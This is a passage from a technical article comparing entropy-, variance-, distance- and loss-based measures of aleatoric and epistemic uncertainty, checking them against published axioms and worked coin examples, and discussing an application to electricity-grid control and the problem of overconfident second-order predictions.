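The epistemic measure doesn't change with the extra spread. Noise has no effect on it as long as each value stays on its own side of the median, because the moves towards the median cancel the moves away from it. The measure therefore fails the strict version of A5. The published proof establishes only the weak version, that the measure can't decrease, and A5 as stated allows either version. Mutual information meets the strict version, and rises from 0.278 to 0.325 bits in this example.

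Criterion A8 says that the total uncertainty about two independent questions equals the sum of the totals for each. Toss two fair coins. Each has a total of 0.5. The pair has four equally likely results, so the best guess is right a quarter of the time and the total is 0.75, not 1. If the separate totals are a and b, the total for the pair is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab.

This equals a + b only if one of the questions has a certain answer.

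A8 also fails on another possible reading, in which it applies to blocks of classes. Sale and colleagues use such blocks to prove the related criterion A7, that the joint total is at most the sum. They split the list of classes, for example putting cat and dog in one block and fox and wolf in the other. With four equally likely classes, each block has a total of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the sum is 1.5, but the total for all four classes is 0.75. Rescaling the probabilities in each block to add up to 1 gives each block a total of 0.5, and the sum is 1, which still differs from 0.75. A8 also refers to independent marginal distributions, which make sense for two questions but not for two blocks of one list, since the blocks' probabilities must add up to 1.

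The published one-sentence proof of A8 derives the property from the fact that the total depends only on the mean prediction. Entropy also depends only on the mean, but it is additive because the logarithm turns products into sums. The total here could also be defined with a logarithm, as −log₂(maxₖ mₖ), which would give two fair coins 1 bit each and 2 bits together.

But this repair breaks A7. Suppose two questions have four possible answers each, a to d, and the six pairs of answers with exactly one "a" are equally likely. Each question's answer is "a" half the time, so each has a total of 1 bit. Each pair has a probability of 1/6, so the joint total is 2.58 bits, more than the 2 bits from adding the separate totals. The original measure does satisfy A7 for pairs of questions, because the chance of at least one wrong guess is never more than the sum of the two separate chances.

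A smaller mistake is in Corollary 4.7, which states that epistemic uncertainty equals K/(K − 1) exactly when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The fraction should be (K − 1)/K, the measure's maximum. Even with that correction, maximal epistemic uncertainty implies zero aleatoric uncertainty, but not the reverse. For example, someone who gives 90% probability to a coin having two heads and 10% to it having two tails has no aleatoric uncertainty, but her epistemic uncertainty is 0.1, not the maximum of 0.5.

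### The total still depends on the mean alone

Sale and colleagues' total depends on the mean prediction, which is what they criticise in the entropy measures, and Dora, Ben and Emil all get 0.5. It also uses less of the mean than entropy does, because it depends only on the probability of the most likely class. Mean predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a total of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits. Whether the third class matters depends on how the prediction will be used, since someone who only has to name one class is wrong half the time in both cases.

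The distance measure improves on entropy most clearly for epistemic uncertainty. The paper's appendix compares two uniform beliefs, one from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other from 0.6 to 1.0. Mutual information is higher for the second (0.068 bits, against 0.039 for the first), but the average distance from the median is 0.1 for both. The distance measure therefore meets the location-shift criterion, A6.

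### Variance, class by class

The variance measures of *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* also pass this test, with simpler arithmetic. They treat each class as a yes-or-no question, such as "cat or not". The label is 1 with probability θₖ and 0 otherwise, and its variance splits into two parts:

mₖ(1 − mₖ) = the average of θₖ(1 − θₖ) + the variance of θₖ.

The left side is the total uncertainty for class k, and the terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Summing each over the classes gives the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of the whole prediction. The summed epistemic part is 0 for Dora, 0.167 for Ben before his tosses and 0.5 for Emil.

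The separate values are useful when mistakes on some classes are more serious than mistakes on others. In an earlier preprint on these measures, Sale and colleagues propose accounting for the relative importance of the classes in the sum.

Shifting a belief doesn't change its variance, and adding noise always increases it, so the variance measures meet the location-shift criterion and the strict version of the spread criterion. Like the distance measures, they fail additivity. Two fair coins each have a total uncertainty of 0.5, but together they have 0.75 instead of the 1 that additivity requires.

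| Criterion | Entropy | Distance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spread always means more epistemic uncertainty (strict A5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| A shift leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged (A6) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Totals for independent questions add up (A8) | Yes | No | No |

All three approaches meet the other six criteria, so variance does at least as well as distance on every criterion listed here and better on strict spreading.

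However, the criteria don't determine which measures to use, because they barely constrain how total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty relate. For example, one could measure total and aleatoric uncertainty with entropy and epistemic uncertainty with variance. This combination meets all nine criteria, including the strict version of A5, because the summed variances never exceed the entropy of the mean. But it mixes units, and no decision obviously requires it.

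*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses the label-wise measures with a more flexible family than the Dirichlet, citing as a reason that they satisfy established axioms. With an ordinary Dirichlet, the epistemic share of total uncertainty is exactly 1/(c + 1) for every class. For Dirichlet(9, 2, 1), it is 1/13, or 7.7%. The share depends only on the concentration c, which evidential training has the most trouble learning.

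### Starting from a loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a loss that fits the decision instead of a list of criteria, an approach that Alamri and colleagues share in part. The three measures are then:

- The total is the lowest loss that a forecaster can expect, given her belief.
- The aleatoric part is the lowest loss she would expect on average if she could learn θ before making her forecast.
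- The epistemic part is the difference, or how much learning θ is worth to her.

Log loss leads back to the entropy measures, and the summed Brier score to the variance measures. The zero-one loss, which counts wrong guesses, gives exactly the total and aleatoric measures of Sale and colleagues. But it gives a different epistemic part. For the cat photograph, the four versions are:

| Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
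|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits | 1.041 | 0.935 | 0.106 |
| Variance | 0.403 | 0.372 | 0.031 |
| Distance | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.117 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.001 |

Under zero-one loss, the epistemic part is tiny because learning θ would hardly ever change the guess. The distance measure is much larger because it counts every uncertainty about the probabilities, whether or not it affects the guess. Across beliefs about a coin, the epistemic parts compare as follows:

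| Belief | Distance | Variance | Zero-one loss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| Even split, 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.108 |
| Even split, 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Even split, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Ben after 7 heads in 10 | 0.106 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

In the second row, the value of learning θ depends on the decision. Someone who has to call heads or tails would call heads whether θ is 0.8 or 1.0, so learning which is right gains her nothing. Someone who has to state a probability under log loss gains more than in the first row. Distance and variance are the same for both rows, which suits someone who wants to estimate θ and cares equally about errors anywhere on the scale.

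Each of these epistemic measures is the smallest average penalty for replacing θ with a single report. Depending on the measure, the penalty is KL divergence, squared error, total variation distance, or the extra wrong guesses. With KL divergence and squared error, the best report is the mean prediction. With total variation distance, the best report for a coin is the median, which is why that measure and aleatoric uncertainty don't add up to total uncertainty.

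The loss-based approach gives each number a meaning. For example, an epistemic value of 0.016 under zero-one loss is a 1.6-point drop in the error rate. The drawback is that users with different losses get different uncertainties for the same Q. Sale and colleagues want general measures that anyone can apply, but their zero-one totals suit some decisions better than others.

The software package *probly*, by Hofman and colleagues, computes entropy-, variance- and distance-based scores from predictions a model has already made, so users don't have to commit to one measure.

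### Returns instead of classes

The distance idea also works for real-valued outcomes. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies it to controlling local electricity grids. The controller learns by trial and error to set generators, batteries and other equipment. For each possible action, a group of neural networks predicts a distribution over the return, which is the total future reward minus penalties for violating the grid's limits. Running these networks with Monte Carlo dropout produces the collection of return distributions used as Q.

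Zhang uses the squared difference between returns instead of assigning 1 to every pair of different classes. The guaranteed return nearest to any distribution is then the distribution's mean, and the squared distance to it is the variance. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore the average variance of the predicted distributions.

For the epistemic part, Zhang finds the single distribution with the lowest average squared distance from the predictions, called the Wasserstein barycentre. When the outcomes are real numbers, each percentile of the barycentre is the average of the predictions' corresponding percentiles, so its 90th percentile is the average of the predicted 90th percentiles. The epistemic uncertainty is the average squared distance between the predictions and the barycentre.

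Suppose two networks predict normal distributions with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their barycentre is a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Each prediction differs from it by 2 in the mean and 1 in the standard deviation, so the epistemic part is 2² + 1² = 5. The aleatoric part is the average variance, (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The total is the squared distance to the nearest certain return, which equals the variance of the two predictions mixed together, 9. The parts add up to 10 because disagreement about the standard deviation counts as epistemic but doesn't enter the total separately. An ordinary variance split ignores that disagreement and would give an aleatoric part of 5 and an epistemic part of 4.

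Zhang tested the epistemic score on a simulated low-voltage power grid with 907 connection points. The unfamiliar conditions included faulty sensor readings, attacks on the sensors, surges in demand and weather data from other sources. With 11 neural networks, the score separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.977 for the best of four conventional detectors. With seven neural networks, its AUROC was 0.971, lower than that of three of the four detectors.

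The score identified harmful conditions much better than the conventional detectors did. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while theirs were between −0.22 and −0.16. Zhang used the score to decide when to hand control to a slower, conventional optimiser. At one threshold, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess penalty cost in critical situations. At a less cautious threshold, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%.

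These results are useful for the controller, but they don't show that the distance measure beats variance or entropy, because Zhang didn't compare the measures on the same predictions. The size of the epistemic score also has no independent meaning here. To keep the networks from becoming too similar, the training loss includes a term that favors disagreement about the mean return, with a weight that the designer chooses. The squared disagreement between means is also part of the epistemic score, so training directly raises the quantity that the controller later uses as a measure of ignorance. Zhang notes that raw scores aren't comparable between separately trained groups of networks, and sets a threshold for each group.

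### What a measure makes of a false report

Sale and colleagues state at the outset that they take Q as given, without asking how the learner obtained it. Two of them, Bengs and Hüllermeier, had already shown that the usual training losses produce a bad Q.

After seven heads in ten tosses, a network that fully minimises the unpenalised outer loss reports a point mass at 0.7. The distance measures give it a total uncertainty of 0.3, an aleatoric part of 0.3 and an epistemic part of 0, so all its uncertainty appears to come from the coin. After a single toss that lands heads, the point mass is at 1 and all three measures are zero.

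No other measure would detect the error. Under a point mass, the variance of θ is zero, learning θ would not reduce the expected loss for any loss function, and the distance to the nearest point mass is zero. A2 also requires zero epistemic uncertainty for every point mass. That is right for Dora, who knows her coin is fair, but wrong for the network. The measure cannot distinguish the two cases because both are represented by point masses.

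Less extreme reports cause the same problem by degrees. All the reports below could describe the same seven heads in ten tosses:

| Source of the report | Report | Distance | Variance | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, uniform prior | Beta(8, 4) | 0.106 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Outer log loss, penalty weight 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Outer log loss, no penalty, training stopped early | Beta(700, 300) | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
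| Outer log loss, no penalty | Point mass at 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measures all put the rows in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. Changing the measure doesn't bring any of the lower rows closer to what ten tosses can support. The inner loss can err in the other direction, because for the same data it allows Beta(0.07, 0.03), whose distance-based epistemic uncertainty is about 0.30.

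Comparisons between learners are also misleading. Anna's honest belief after 10,000 tosses has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.004 on the distance measure, but a network that has collapsed to a point mass after ten tosses scores lower.
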